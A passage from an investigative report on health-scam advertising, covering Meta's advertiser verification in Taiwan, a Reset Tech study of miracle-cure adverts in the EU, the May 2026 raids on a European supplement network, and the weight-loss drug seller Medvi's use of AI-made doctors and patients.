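The two figures probably measure different things. Meta's tests measured the immediate effect of verification. The ministry's figures cover a year in which it also used an AI system to scan Meta's adverts, opened a public reporting portal and enforced the 24-hour rule. They cover only the two kinds of scam that officials were searching for hardest, and may not include adverts that officials didn't find. The ministry is also reporting on its own policy. The 29 per cent figure is the better estimate of what an identity check does by itself, though it is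 the upper end of the range.

Other internal figures help explain why the fall was not larger. Meta's staff found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that refers to volume, about a third of the problematic advertising came from advertisers who had already submitted their details, so verification alone would not have removed it.

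Later official figures don't settle the question. In September 2026 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam adverts in Taiwan since March 2024, or nearly 400,000 a month, and had disabled more than 40,000 accounts that placed them. The total covers months both before and after verification began, and a large number of removals can reflect good detection, a lot of fraud or both. The ministry also said that fraudsters were frequently rotating accounts, 20 months after the identity rules took effect, and it asked platforms to identify related accounts so that banned advertisers could not return.

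### Where the adverts went

Meta lost little money from Taiwan's verification law because its system showed the blocked adverts in other countries instead. An advertiser on Facebook can choose several countries at once, and the software decides where to spend the budget. Suppose a seller of fake joint cream sets a budget of $1,000 a day for Taiwan and four other countries. When Taiwan starts to require verification and the seller doesn't comply, the system stops showing the adverts there and spends the $1,000 in the other four. In March 2025 Meta's staff wrote that revenue from Taiwan had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move there too.

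This displacement takes no effort from the seller, who doesn't have to find a new supplier or open a new account. Brinkley, by contrast, had to build a radio station in Mexico to get around a national control. The seller loses only the difference between what the adverts would have earned in Taiwan and what they earn elsewhere. Meta's staff concluded that verification would mostly move scams to other countries unless the company enforced it everywhere, and warned that regulators in the newly affected countries might respond with rules of their own.

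A test by Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, is consistent with this account. In November 2025 he placed adverts asking people whether they wanted a 10 per cent weekly return, which broke Meta's rules on get-rich-quick schemes. Meta's system did not let him target Taiwan or Singapore. In the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil, the adverts began to appear within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people. More than three dozen replied, and he told them it had been a test.

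### Rented accounts and false papers

Horwitz ran his adverts through other people's accounts. Meta can't sell directly to most advertisers in China, so it works through 11 large Chinese agencies, which share their accounts with smaller agencies. Three of the smaller ones, in Vietnam, Hong Kong and Estonia, took his business after he told them he meant to break the rules. Each charged $30 or less to open an account, plus a commission on his spending, so an advertising account costs far less to replace than a merchant account.

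These accounts also came with protection. When Meta's software flagged an advert from one of the large agencies, the advert stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. One agency advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension" than with its competitors.

In a system like this, the platform may verify the agency without learning anything about the client. Meta's staff found that half of the $240 million a year in advertising from newly verified Chinese resellers broke its safety rules. Another company, Beijing Tengze Technology, was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide while more than half of its adverts broke the rules on deception. Reuters tried to visit its registered headquarters and found that the address did not exist.

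Generative AI makes some of these checks easier to pass. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese business reported that advertisers used AI to fake documents in case Meta asked for proof. A fake business licence works best against a platform that only looks at a scan. It works less well if the platform looks the company up in an official register or compares the name with a bank account, which is one of the methods Taiwan accepts. A seller can still hire a straw owner with genuine papers, as the free-trial sellers did, but that costs more.

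Meta's own AI tools also helped Horwitz. One, called Advantage+, offered ten new versions of his advert with different pictures and more enticing wording. It also offered to test them all and spend his money on whichever worked best. A health fraudster with the same tool would not need a chatbot to write the copy.

### Deepfake doctors in Taiwan

Taiwanese patients still see fabricated endorsements of false cures. In *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled*, a 2026 article for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Wei-Ting Chen interviewed doctors whose faces and voices fraudsters had copied. In March 2026, several AI-altered videos of Da-Wen Lu, a glaucoma specialist, promoted supplements for dry eyes and cardiovascular health. Other videos used the chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital to sell lozenges that supposedly reverse lung scarring. He has put up a notice outside his clinic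 that reads "I do not sell medicine."

The sellers worked in much the same way as the pharmacies of 2010. The fact-checkers looked up three shops that sold products under Lu's name. All three hid the owner's identity and had registered their web addresses for only a year, two in China and one in Arizona. Many of the products that patients brought to Lu's clinic came from Chinese factories, and some of the eye drops may contain little more than salt water. Taiwanese police can do little about a seller in another country even if they learn the name, which weakens one of the main benefits of an identity check.

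The article shows that the law has not ended this trade, but it gives no figure to compare with the ministry's 94 per cent. The doctors described what they and their patients had noticed, and the article doesn't separate paid adverts from ordinary posts. Advertiser verification covers only the paid ones. Meta's staff estimated in December 2024 that users across its platforms met 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, including false cures promoted in groups for cancer patients, and 15 billion scam adverts. A seller who fails the advertiser check can join such a group with an ordinary account.

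Some AI-made health content needs no advertiser. The FactCheck Center and a government cybersecurity institute studied 74 YouTube channels on which AI-generated "doctors" in white coats gave health advice. The channels looked mass-produced. Nearly two-thirds had names built from the same few words, and some account names still contained Vietnamese, Polish or Portuguese words, perhaps from earlier use in another market. Fifteen switched overnight from health to topics such as war and welfare payments, which suggests that their owners cared more about attracting viewers than selling a particular remedy.

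### What verification would cost Meta

According to the internal documents, Meta could start verifying every advertiser in any country within six weeks. Its staff estimated that verification worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and expected the company to lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue from advertisers who were not verified. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is up to $7.9 billion a year. Google began moving to universal verification in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 per cent of its advertisers. In April 2025, Meta reviewers who had been reading fraudsters' forums concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google.

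Meta projected in late 2024 that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It earned about $7 billion a year of that from scam adverts that showed clear signs of fraud. If both percentages are right, verification would remove less than half of the banned advertising, even if every advertiser it blocked were dishonest.

Meta's software banned an advertiser only when it calculated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. A company that set this threshold by weighing the two kinds of mistake would be treating one wrongly banned honest advertiser as equal to 19 fraudsters left alone. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take steps that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, or about $135 million.

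Meta charged advertisers below the threshold more for their adverts, a practice it calls a penalty bid. This can deter sellers without proof of fraud because it cuts their margin. For example, if an affiliate earns $80 for each sale of a keto product and spends $60 on adverts to get it, a 50 per cent penalty would raise the spending to $90, and the affiliate would stop. An affiliate who spends $40 would pay $60 and carry on. The platform earns more from each suspicious advert that still runs.

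Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but he did not give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that tests of the penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. He also denied that Meta acts against scams only when regulators force it to, and said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools. He said 70 per cent of revenue now comes from verified advertisers, and that user reports of scam adverts fell by 58 per cent over 18 months.

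User reports are an imperfect measure because people may stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudsters' messages. Outside counts can also mislead. When Japanese officials began searching Meta's public library of adverts for scams, Meta's staff ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found, until on some days the searches returned none. Stone said that this removed the adverts from the platforms as well as the library. But it would remove scams that matched the officials' searches more thoroughly than other scams. Japan did not go on to require verification. Reuters listed several other markets where Meta used the method, but not Taiwan.

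Worldwide, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam adverts, while the ones with the highest legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months. In Taiwan, by contrast, it faced a fine for each advert, and its staff thought the total could be more than it could afford. They also estimated that if Europe and Britain made Meta liable for users' losses, it could owe up to $9.3 billion, close to the $9.9 billion that universal verification might cost in its first year.

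## Miracle cures on Facebook and the European raids of May 2026

Facebook ran Jeff Horwitz's test adverts in the European Union, and sellers of false cures have had much the same access for years. Reset Tech, a research group headquartered in Germany, collected their adverts between 2024 and 2026, and Atanasova published the results in April 2026. Four weeks later, on 12 May, police in six countries raided a network that sold the same kind of product. The researchers could not see the money. The police found some of it, along with the call centres and warehouses, but published little about the advertising.

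### The products and the adverts

Reset Tech started with about 20 supposed remedies for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, joint pain, obesity and impotence, and expanded the list to 390 as it found more. Before adding a product, the researchers looked for adverts on both Facebook and Google (with a few exceptions), an advertiser that also promoted a product already on the list, and a listing on certain websites that sell such products or pose as patient review portals. Because each new product had to be linked to an earlier one, the list is a good guide to one connected trade, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all supplement adverts in Europe are deceptive.

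Regulators and consumer organisations had warned about 76 of the products, or roughly 20 per cent, between 2018 and 2025. Some warnings concerned the contents, as when the FDA tested ABslim, a slimming product, in 2018 and found dangerous ingredients. Others concerned the claims. Austria's regulator classed Gluconol as an illegal drug in 2022 because its sellers said it treated diabetes. The researchers say the same websites sell the other 314 products alongside the flagged ones, but don't claim that those 314 are dangerous. Despite the warnings, ABslim still appeared in Facebook adverts in several languages, and sellers bought Google adverts for web addresses containing the word "Gluconol".

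| | Facebook | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts collected | 350,549 | 2,073 |
| Advertisers | 22,320 pages | 472 accounts |
| Audience in the EU | Total reach of almost 878 million | 5.9 to 8.3 million impressions |
| How researchers could search the archive | By phrase, product, company or advertiser | By advertiser or web address only |

The total reach is almost twice the population of the EU because Facebook counts the people who saw each advert separately, so someone who saw 30 of the adverts is counted 30 times. The average advert reached about 2,500 people. Hungary and Romania each account for 110 million of the total. Hungary has fewer than ten million inhabitants, so its share is about 11 adverts per inhabitant.

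Both counts of adverts are too low, Google's probably by much more. Its archive can't be searched by the words in an advert, so the researchers mostly found text adverts for sites with a product's name in the address. On Facebook they had trouble finding video adverts, which rarely name the product in writing. Meta also deletes many commercial adverts from its archive, so the small number from before 2023 doesn't show how active the trade was then.

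Diabetes is mentioned in the text of 16,733 Facebook adverts, and prostatitis in 36,543. In 1,221 adverts the sellers attacked metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, sometimes with a testimonial from an invented patient who had stopped taking it. Meta's rules forbid adverts that promise to cure an incurable disease, and diabetes is the first example on their list.

### Disposable pages

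A business advertises on Facebook from a page, which is free to set up. The pages in the study ran an average of about 16 adverts each. Many had no followers, and their owners had created them shortly before the first advert.

The 3,312 pages in the largest group had names made of two rare or invented words, such as "Ectogenic Pedaliaceae", along with addresses in Tallinn, Estonian phone numbers and landscape photographs. A script probably created them. Before advertising, the operators usually published a few ordinary posts, apparently to make the pages look established. Meta had left 99 per cent of these pages open in March 2026, more than a year after they stopped advertising.

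More than 1,200 other pages came from networks that Reset Tech had already publicly described. One of those networks had 242,000 pages, some of which had also carried adverts for "Doppelganger", a Russian influence campaign. About 1,800 pages had the name of a product, and 1,650 of those could start advertising at any time. Another 83 seem to have been stolen from restaurants, photo studios and other small businesses, and one had belonged to an Indian film.

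A seller with this many pages in reserve can replace a closed one at almost no cost, so closing pages one at a time will almost never make the trade unprofitable. But the habits that make the pages cheap to produce also make them easy to recognise. Anyone who has seen ten of the Tallinn pages can describe the rest, so Meta could close the whole group at once. LegitScript gave payment companies similar advice about related merchant accounts. The seller would then need new pages with a new pattern, which would still be cheap but would take time to build up.

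### Getting past the reviewers

Meta removes more adverts that name a disease or a product than it did in 2023 and 2024, so sellers have begun to hide both. Some use a Facebook format that holds several pictures, starting with up to nine images of furniture, clothes or food, each linked to a site such as Amazon, and putting the false cure last. Others make the bottle a small detail in a photograph of a landscape or an animal, or replace letters with lookalike symbols. One advert shows the word "diabetes" in the style of the Snickers logo. The links to the shop pass through several web addresses, so losing one doesn't interrupt sales.

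None of these tricks requires AI. Sellers could use it to reword their adverts endlessly, but many have not. In February 2026, 97 German adverts carried the same paragraph about a patient who threw away his metformin, in wording that sellers had used since 2023. A Czech advert in the collection called metformin a path to disease and premature death. Around 2020, a Romanian advert used almost the same words about prescription diabetes drugs, according to *The dietary supplement mega-scam*, an undercover investigation by the Romanian news site Recorder. A program that looked for old text could have found these adverts. AI could defeat such programs, but these sellers faced so little matching that they had no reason to change the text.

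### Adverts removed, pages left open

By March 2026, 67 per cent of the Facebook adverts were no longer visible in Meta's archive, but Meta had disabled only 24 per cent of the pages. Atanasova concludes that Facebook removes adverts rather than advertisers, as she had found in a smaller study in 2024. The notices Meta leaves in place of missing adverts make this less clear.

| Status in Meta's archive | Adverts | Share |
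|---|---|---|
| Still visible | 113,242 | 32% |
| "No longer available", with no reason given | 159,307 | 45% |
| Meta had disabled the page or account | 60,793 | 17% |
| The content broke Meta's rules | 17,206 | 5% |

An advert in the second row may have broken a rule, or its budget may have run out. Counting only adverts with a stated reason, Meta removed 22 per cent, which is close to its figure for pages. More than three-quarters of those removals happened because Meta had disabled the page or account. The 67 per cent therefore doesn't show that Meta is much tougher on adverts than on advertisers. The 16,981 pages that stayed open are more telling. Each had advertised at least one product on the list, and the people behind the disabled pages may well have had other pages.

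In response to the study, Meta said it was investigating and would remove any adverts it found that broke its rules, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook, Google ‘profited from adverts for illegal medicines’, report claims* (2026). Meta did not mention the pages, whose advertising also earns it money.

The Google adverts were milder, usually offering 50 per cent off and warning that stocks were low. Google had verified the identity of 92 per cent of the advertisers, and the researchers found no sign that it had disabled any of them for breaking its rules. About three-quarters advertised under a personal name, and most were outside the EU, chiefly in Brazil. None was a registered pharmacy or drug manufacturer. Some were freelancers with a genuine tax number, and affiliates like these can pass an identity check without lying about who they are.

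Google also bans adverts for products that have been the subject of an official warning. It could enforce this by comparing each advert with a list of the 76 flagged names, which would stop adverts for those products until their sellers renamed them.

### Real doctors and invented doctors

Sellers use the identities of many real doctors to promote their products. The researchers found the names of 350 public figures in the text of Facebook adverts, and at least 230 of them were doctors with practices in Europe. This is an undercount, because many adverts show a famous face without a name. The simplest adverts put a false quotation beside a stolen photograph. In others, the seller edits the photograph so that the doctor appears to hold the bottle, which requires only ordinary photo software. Sellers also use deepfake videos in which the doctor appears to explain or recommend the treatment.

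Other doctors in the adverts do not exist. At least 1,480 of the pages combined a medical title with a made-up name. Long before current AI tools, Recorder's reporters investigated a "Dr Andrei Savinski" who praised a blood pressure powder called Detonic on a Romanian website. A search for his photograph showed the same man presented as a doctor in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Hungary, with a different name each time.

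Whether the doctor in an advert is real affects who can stop it. A real doctor has a reputation to protect and can prove that the endorsement is false. The Bulgarian part of the May operation started when Miroslav Nenkov, a former acting health minister, reported that misleading adverts were using his name and image, according to Radkova's *International fraud ring sold supplements as miracle cures* (2026). Dr Savinski is invented, so nobody has the same reason to complain, and AI companies' rules against copying a person's likeness don't apply.

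AI also makes an invented doctor harder to expose. Recorder caught Savinski because one photograph appeared under five names. An image model can now make a new face for each country, and a search for that face will find nothing. Checking a medical register would still work, because a made-up name won't be in it. If Meta checked the name on every page that uses the title "Dr" or "Prof.", it could close the pages with invented names and ask the real doctors whether they had agreed to the use of their names. Sellers could respond by dropping the title, but they would lose some of the authority it gives them.

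Atanasova reports that sellers began to use much more AI-made material in 2025, including fake doctors, news presenters, pictures of amputations and more polished product photographs. She does not estimate its share of the adverts, and a count would probably miss many deepfakes because video adverts were hard to find. Moldovan police said in IGP's *Destructurarea unui grup infracțional, care înșela victime cu boli grave* that the network raided in May used AI to make its video and written adverts. Komersant Ukrainian's *Counterfeit medicines worth hundreds of millions of euros*, an account of Europol's announcement, also lists deepfakes among the network's methods. None of these sources measured whether the deepfakes sold more pills.

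Affiliates may have gained less from AI than it seems, because they already had most of what it offers. When Recorder's reporters went undercover in an affiliate programme that paid $20 an order, they received photographs, sales copy, invented testimonials, ready-made web pages and help with translation. AI would save money mainly for the company that prepares this kit, and that company spreads the cost over all its affiliates. AI matters more to someone who wants to start without such a company.

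### The raids of 12 May 2026

Authorities from 15 countries took part in the operation, according to *Takedown of criminal group selling fake medicines and supplements* (2026) by Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together across borders. Police searched call centres, warehouses and other sites in Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Moldova, while the other countries helped gather evidence. Eurojust put the network's suspected transactions at at least €240 million. These are still allegations, and the investigation continues.

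The leaders set up companies with registered offices and bank accounts, which made the business look legal. One company recruited affiliates and trained them to create fake social media accounts that would escape detection, according to Romanian prosecutors in Tobias's *Raids on the counterfeit dietary supplement ring* (2026). Some of the training cost money. An affiliate's advert led to a web page where customers entered their phone number. An operator then rang the customer, often claiming to be a doctor, and presented the supplement as a treatment for a serious disease. The affiliate earned a fixed commission if the customer ordered.

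The products had no effect on the body and contained similar ingredients, whatever disease they were supposed to treat. When one attracted too many complaints, the network renamed it and put it back on sale, using more than 400 names in all. Health authorities that warn the public about products by name, as they did with the 76 on Reset Tech's list, can't keep up with a seller who only has to print a new label. A warning about the ingredients would last longer, but only a laboratory can identify them.

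The phone calls probably did more harm than the adverts, because an operator could answer a customer's doubts. A former operator from Chișinău, Moldova, told Recorder that she rang about 200 people a day and was instructed to tell them to stop taking their prescribed drugs. When a diabetic woman complained that her blood sugar had risen after four packs, the operator was supposed to pose as a doctor and sell her six more. The operator resigned instead, after two weeks. Cornea's *Scam network selling fake diabetes "miracle cures" investigated after targeting several Moldovans* describes a 71-year-old Romanian man who gradually gave up his diabetes treatment, spent tens of thousands of euros on supplements, and died of complications of the disease.

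The operator earned about $400 a month, or about ten cents a call at 200 calls a day over 20 working days. A seller who replaced her with an AI voice could therefore save very little on wages, but the AI could speak any language and would not resign over a sick customer.

### Why the official figures differ

Eurojust reported 113 searches. A few days later Europol, the EU's police agency, reported 138, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol helps dismantle €240m counterfeit medicine network across Europe* (2026). Both agencies gave the same date and the same six countries, so the later figure is probably a fuller count, though neither explained the difference.

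Eurojust and Europol also disagree about when the network began. Eurojust dated its activities from 2019, while Europol said that it had operated for nearly two decades. The Romanian prosecutors' case covers the period from 2019 to the day of the raids, so the business may have started before 2019. Recorder's findings support this, if it was investigating the same network. It traced part of the trade to Everad, a Ukrainian affiliate company whose coordinators had set up a Romanian firm in 2016. Moldovan police called the May operation "Wolf of Everad", although Eurojust did not name the company.

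The number of arrests depends on whether it includes the ten people detained in Moldova. Europol reported at least nine arrests. *Romanian Authorities Bust Fake Medicine Network with Warehouse in Bulgaria*, from the Bulgarian news agency BTA, listed six people detained in Romania, three in Poland and ten in Moldova. The Romanian and Polish figures add up to Europol's nine. Moldovan police said their ten suspects, phone operators aged 19 to 33 who worked from home, were cooperating and had not been kept in custody.

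The €240 million is the least certain figure. Romanian prosecutors listed losses of at least 371 million lei, €108 million and smaller sums in Bulgarian and Hungarian currency, for a total of roughly €185 million. The €240 million may include transactions outside their case. Moldovan police gave it as the supplement network's turnover, but elsewhere in the same statement they described it as the proceeds of an investment fraud, so they may have confused the two cases.

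Europol also said that up to €70 million of the total came in 2021, before ChatGPT existed or convincing deepfakes were easy to make. If all of the remaining €170 million dates from 2019 onwards, the other years averaged about €27 million, and less if some of it is older. Although sales may have picked up again after 2023, the published figures show only that the trade could reach its greatest size with stolen photographs, translated slogans and people on the phone.

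### How buyers paid

Neither Eurojust nor the Romanian prosecutors explained in their announcements how customers paid. They most likely paid cash on delivery. The order form asked for a phone number, an operator confirmed the order and a courier brought the parcel. When Recorder's reporters ordered Detonic, the courier told them that he delivered a great many packs in his part of Bucharest. A seller could easily arrange cash on delivery. Cargus, a Romanian courier company, tells business customers that recipients can pay the courier in cash or by card and that it passes the money on to the sender, though these are general terms that don't concern this network. Operators may also have taken some card numbers by phone.

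If buyers did pay at the door, the card networks' controls would have had little effect on the business. No issuing bank can reverse a cash payment, so there are no chargebacks to count. The seller doesn't need a merchant account, so there is none for an acquiring bank to close, and Mastercard's MATCH list has no effect. Even if the buyer pays the courier by card, the payment goes through the courier's merchant account, and the seller's name may never reach the card network. Test purchases, which worked against the online pharmacies, would lead investigators to the courier.

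Customers can still refuse a parcel, the nearest thing to a chargeback, but a refusal does the seller much less damage. Suppose a seller sends 1,000 parcels at €35 each, customers refuse 200, and each wasted trip costs €8. The seller loses €1,600 and still collects €28,000. A merchant with disputes on 20 per cent of its card payments would be far above the usual threshold of 1 per cent. Once customers have paid the courier, they have to ask the sender for a refund. The sender of the Detonic parcel was a company that shared its London address with many other firms.

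The pharmacies that sold to Americans had a much harder time without cards, because most of their customers would not use an unfamiliar way to pay. In Romania, paying the courier is an ordinary way to shop online. A card ban that would ruin a seller in Ohio might therefore barely affect one in Romania.

Cash on delivery makes the courier company a gatekeeper, because it knows who sends the parcels, how many customers refuse them and which bank account receives the money. It could drop a sender after a warning from a health authority, but the seller could then hire another courier, probably within a few days. The seller's bank could also close the account, but it isn't liable for disputed sales, so it has less reason to watch the seller than an acquiring bank does. Europol said that investigators had looked into logistics firms involved in the distribution, but it isn't clear from reports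 of the operation what those firms knew.

### What the network lost

Police seized 250,000 boxes and bottles in Romania, which would have sold for about €8.8 million at the average price of €35. That is roughly three months of sales at the network's average rate since 2019. Replacing the stock would cost the sellers about €500,000 if they spent the same share of revenue on it as the pharmacy programmes GlavMed and SpamIt spent on drugs, about 6 per cent.

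Europol valued everything seized, including cash, property and supplements, at €17.7 million or more. If the network kept 10 to 20 per cent of its revenue, as the successful pharmacy programmes did, its total profit was between €24 million and €48 million, and the seizures equalled roughly a third to three-quarters of that. The true share is lower if the €17.7 million includes the stock at its retail price. Polish authorities also froze €1.8 million, and Romania blocked 196 websites, each of which a seller could replace for about a dollar.

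The detentions are harder to recover from, because a seller in custody can't just set up a new website. Cross-border arrests also address the problem Brinkley posed when he moved to Mexico. Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Moldova formed a joint investigation team so that prosecutors in each country could use what the others found. The arrests took ten coordination meetings and evidence from companies in eight other countries, and by then the network had been trading for at least seven years.

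Part of the delay came from gaps in Romanian law. Recorder sent a list of 22 products to the institute that authorised plant supplements, and the institute replied that it had approved none of them. It had no power to punish the sellers and could only tell the police, who said the law gave them no means to act. The consumer protection agency said the matter was outside its remit. A draft law had been before parliament for eight years.

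Romanian prosecutors said that the network's members included Russians and Ukrainians, but neither Russia nor Ukraine was among the 15 countries that took part. Around 2020, a Moscow company boasted that it had made more than 1,000 products for affiliate programmes in five years. A seller with access to such a supplier could restart with new labels, and its affiliates could promote another company's products in the meantime. The announcements mention no arrests of affiliates.

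### Signs of a return

The announcements came within a week of the raids, too soon to show whether sales recovered, so earlier raids are a better guide. In May 2020 Ukraine's security service searched the offices of a supplement seller and found more than $1.1 million in cash. Ukrainian media identified the company as Everad. Recorder, which reported the search, found that the products were still on sale in Romania. The manager of Everad's Romanian partner told Recorder's reporters that he had stopped selling unapproved supplements, but when they ordered one shortly afterwards, an operator called back within half an hour. If Everad was part of the network raided in 2026, that network's best year came after the 2020 search.

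Moldovan police had also raided the trade before. Mihalache's *Four call centers in Chisinau* describes 28 searches at four centres where more than 80 people worked. Police detained six people, and some of the other operators were in Russia. The ten Moldovan suspects in the 2026 case worked from home, so police have to find them one at a time. They may have been adapting to the earlier raid, but they may also have belonged to a different network, and many other kinds of office work have moved into people's homes.

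A Canadian case shows that seizing one seller's products may have little effect on the rest of a market. In August 2025 Health Canada announced that it had seized 42 unauthorised injectable peptide drugs from a vendor. Four months later Reset Tech found 324 active adverts on Meta's platforms that offered injectable peptides to Canadians. When it looked again on 22 December, it found 28 new ones, 26 of which had first appeared that day or the day before.

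In Europe, the Facebook pages are also worth watching. In March 2026, two months before the raids, 1,650 pages named after products on Reset Tech's list could start advertising at any time, and the raids did not directly affect them. If the network or its rivals return, some of their adverts may run from pages that the researchers have already reported.

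## Medvi, a drug seller that ran its marketing on AI tools

The European supplement network paid people to phone its customers and gave affiliates ready-made photographs and scripts, so it had little need for AI. Medvi, an American company that sells prescription weight-loss drugs online, built its marketing on AI from the start, as its founder has said publicly. Reporters, private litigants and the FDA each objected to its adverts at a known date, so we can see roughly what changed after each objection.

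### Two employees and five AI tools

Matthew Gallagher started Medvi in Los Angeles with $20,000, according to Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales*. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* (2026) puts its 2025 sales at $401 million. On 2 April 2026 the *New York Times*, which had seen the accounts, reported that Medvi was on course for $1.8 billion in sales that year with two full-time employees, Gallagher and his brother Elliot. The company also used contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies.

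Gallagher said he used the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the image generator Midjourney and the video generator Runway to build the business, according to *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026). Anyone can subscribe to these services, and losing one account would probably have done him little harm while the others stayed open. Medvi relied on two companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, rather than AI for doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance, which left it to find customers.

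Medvi reported 250,000 customers by the end of 2025, so it took in very roughly $1,600 from each. Much of that went to the doctors and pharmacies, but the rest still left far more money for advertising than the sale of a bottle of keto pills does.

### Compounded drugs

Medvi mainly sells GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. The best known are semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, and tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Medvi's versions are compounded, meaning a pharmacy mixes them. The FDA does not review the safety, effectiveness or quality of compounded drugs before they go on sale.

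US law generally forbids pharmacies to copy an approved drug, with exceptions, including during shortages. The FDA declared the shortage of tirzepatide injections over in December 2024 and that of semaglutide in February 2025. Many sellers then switched to "personalized" mixtures, often with added vitamin B12, and argued that these were not copies. On 1 April 2026, the day before the *Times* profile, the FDA said that such a mixture may still be a copy unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for the individual patient.

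Compounded injections can therefore still be sold lawfully, but under tighter limits than when Medvi began. People were still arguing over those limits in November 2026, when *'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Parduhn, 2026) reported on a debate at a health industry conference. Supporters of compounding said it lowers prices and helps patients who need an individual version of a drug.

Customers who received properly made semaglutide got a drug that works, unlike the buyers of the European supplements. The main complaint about the injections is that Medvi misled people to sell them. Its tirzepatide tablets are harder to defend. Eli Lilly, which makes tirzepatide, sold it only as an injection, according to EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer*. A lawsuit against OpenLoop and a pharmacy alleges that digestive enzymes destroy the drug before it reaches the blood.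 Rybelsus, an approved semaglutide tablet, needs a special ingredient for the body to absorb even about 1 per cent of the dose. The claim that the tirzepatide tablets cause weight loss is unproven, and selling them on that claim is health fraud in the ordinary sense.

### Invented patients and invented doctors

Maggie Harrison Dupré, a reporter for the news site Futurism, came across Medvi in May 2025 through an advert showing a garbled, AI-made box of Ozempic. Her article *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation* describes what she found on the company's website. "Michael P", who had supposedly lost 48 pounds with Medvi, was a Reddit user who had lost weight in the mid-2010s by giving up alcohol. Somebody had replaced his face, apparently using AI. The pictures of "Sandra K" came from a 2021 *Newsweek* article. The site also listed a doctor who said he had nothing to do with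 the company and displayed the logos of newspapers that had never covered it.

Gallagher later acknowledged to the *Times* that the first version of the site used AI-generated photographs and other people's weight-loss pictures with the faces changed. The *Times* called these "shortcuts" and reported that he had since swapped in pictures of real customers.

On 3 April 2026 Buntz searched Meta's public ad archive for "medvi" and found more than 5,000 active adverts, many from pages in the names of doctors who do not seem to exist. One was "Professor Albust Dongledore". Another, "Dr. Robert Whitworth", advertised Medvi's erectile dysfunction product from a page that Facebook categorised as an entertainment website. The page gave an address in Montana that Buntz could not find. Several of these doctors recited the same script.

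Buntz also summarises *Medvi, the AI-powered telehealth company, is fueled by ads from doctors* (Newsham, 2026), a Business Insider investigation. One "doctor" had a page with an Angolan phone number previously connected to a gospel musician, and another's page was tied to a clothing shop in the Republic of Congo. Some of the portraits still carried the watermark of Gemini, Google's AI model, which was not among the tools Gallagher had named. European supplement sellers took over other people's pages in much the same way.

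Gallagher's defences are hard to reconcile. He told Business Insider that Medvi had a clear policy of either disclosing when an actor or AI portrayed a doctor, or not using such portrayals. A disclaimer at the foot of its website did warn that people in its adverts "may be actors or AI portraying doctors". On social media he compared the invented doctors to the stock photographs that advertisers have always used. Then, in a statement on 8 April, Medvi said it had only recently become aware of adverts that might show AI-generated doctors, and that it now prohibited them.

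A patient who reads "Dr. Robert Whitworth" beside a prescription drug will reasonably assume that a doctor of that name exists and recommends it. The comparison to stock photographs is partly fair, since toothpaste ads have used models in white coats for decades, but a stock photograph doesn't come with a name or medical degree.

### The affiliate defence

Gallagher's other defence is that affiliates were responsible. He told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising went through them and that the company worked to take down adverts with fake doctors. He gave the same explanation for medvi.io, the website that the FDA cited in its warning letter of February 2026. The company's own address is medvi.org, and Gallagher said an affiliate marketing agency ran medvi.io with outdated copy. "My company MEDVi has never received a letter from the FDA," he said in the statement.

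Dupré (2026, *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*) and Buntz both found evidence against this. The FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi". In May 2025 medvi.io had no notice that an affiliate ran it, and it gave a medvi.org email address for enquiries. Medvi did not answer when Dupré asked who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site.

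The two main sites also showed much the same things, and there was a third.

| Web address | What it showed | What Medvi said about it |
|---|---|---|
| medvi.org | Altered patient photographs until May 2025; Medvi-branded drug bottles in December 2025; new and apparently AI-made patients in March 2026 | Its own site |
| medvi.io | The same altered photographs in May 2025; the claims the FDA cited, from December 2025; shut by April 2026 | An affiliate's site |
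| medv.co | Medvi's logo and apparently AI-made before-and-after photographs in April 2026; its legal pages led to medvi.org | No explanation found by reporters |

So even if an affiliate ran medvi.io, around the time of the FDA's review the company's own homepage showed one of the things the agency objected to.

The defence that affiliates were responsible is more plausible for the Facebook pages, because affiliates do behave like this and nobody has shown who paid for each advert. Yet a merchant can use the code in each affiliate's link to see who sent a customer, and can stop paying that affiliate. A lawsuit filed in March 2026 describes a spam email whose link led to a Medvi page with tracking details in the address. If those details identified the sender, Medvi could have cut the sender off as soon as someone complained. Under the FTC's guidance, people other than the writer can also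 be responsible for a misleading health advert, so showing that an affiliate wrote one doesn't settle who is liable.

### Press reports and private lawsuits, 2025

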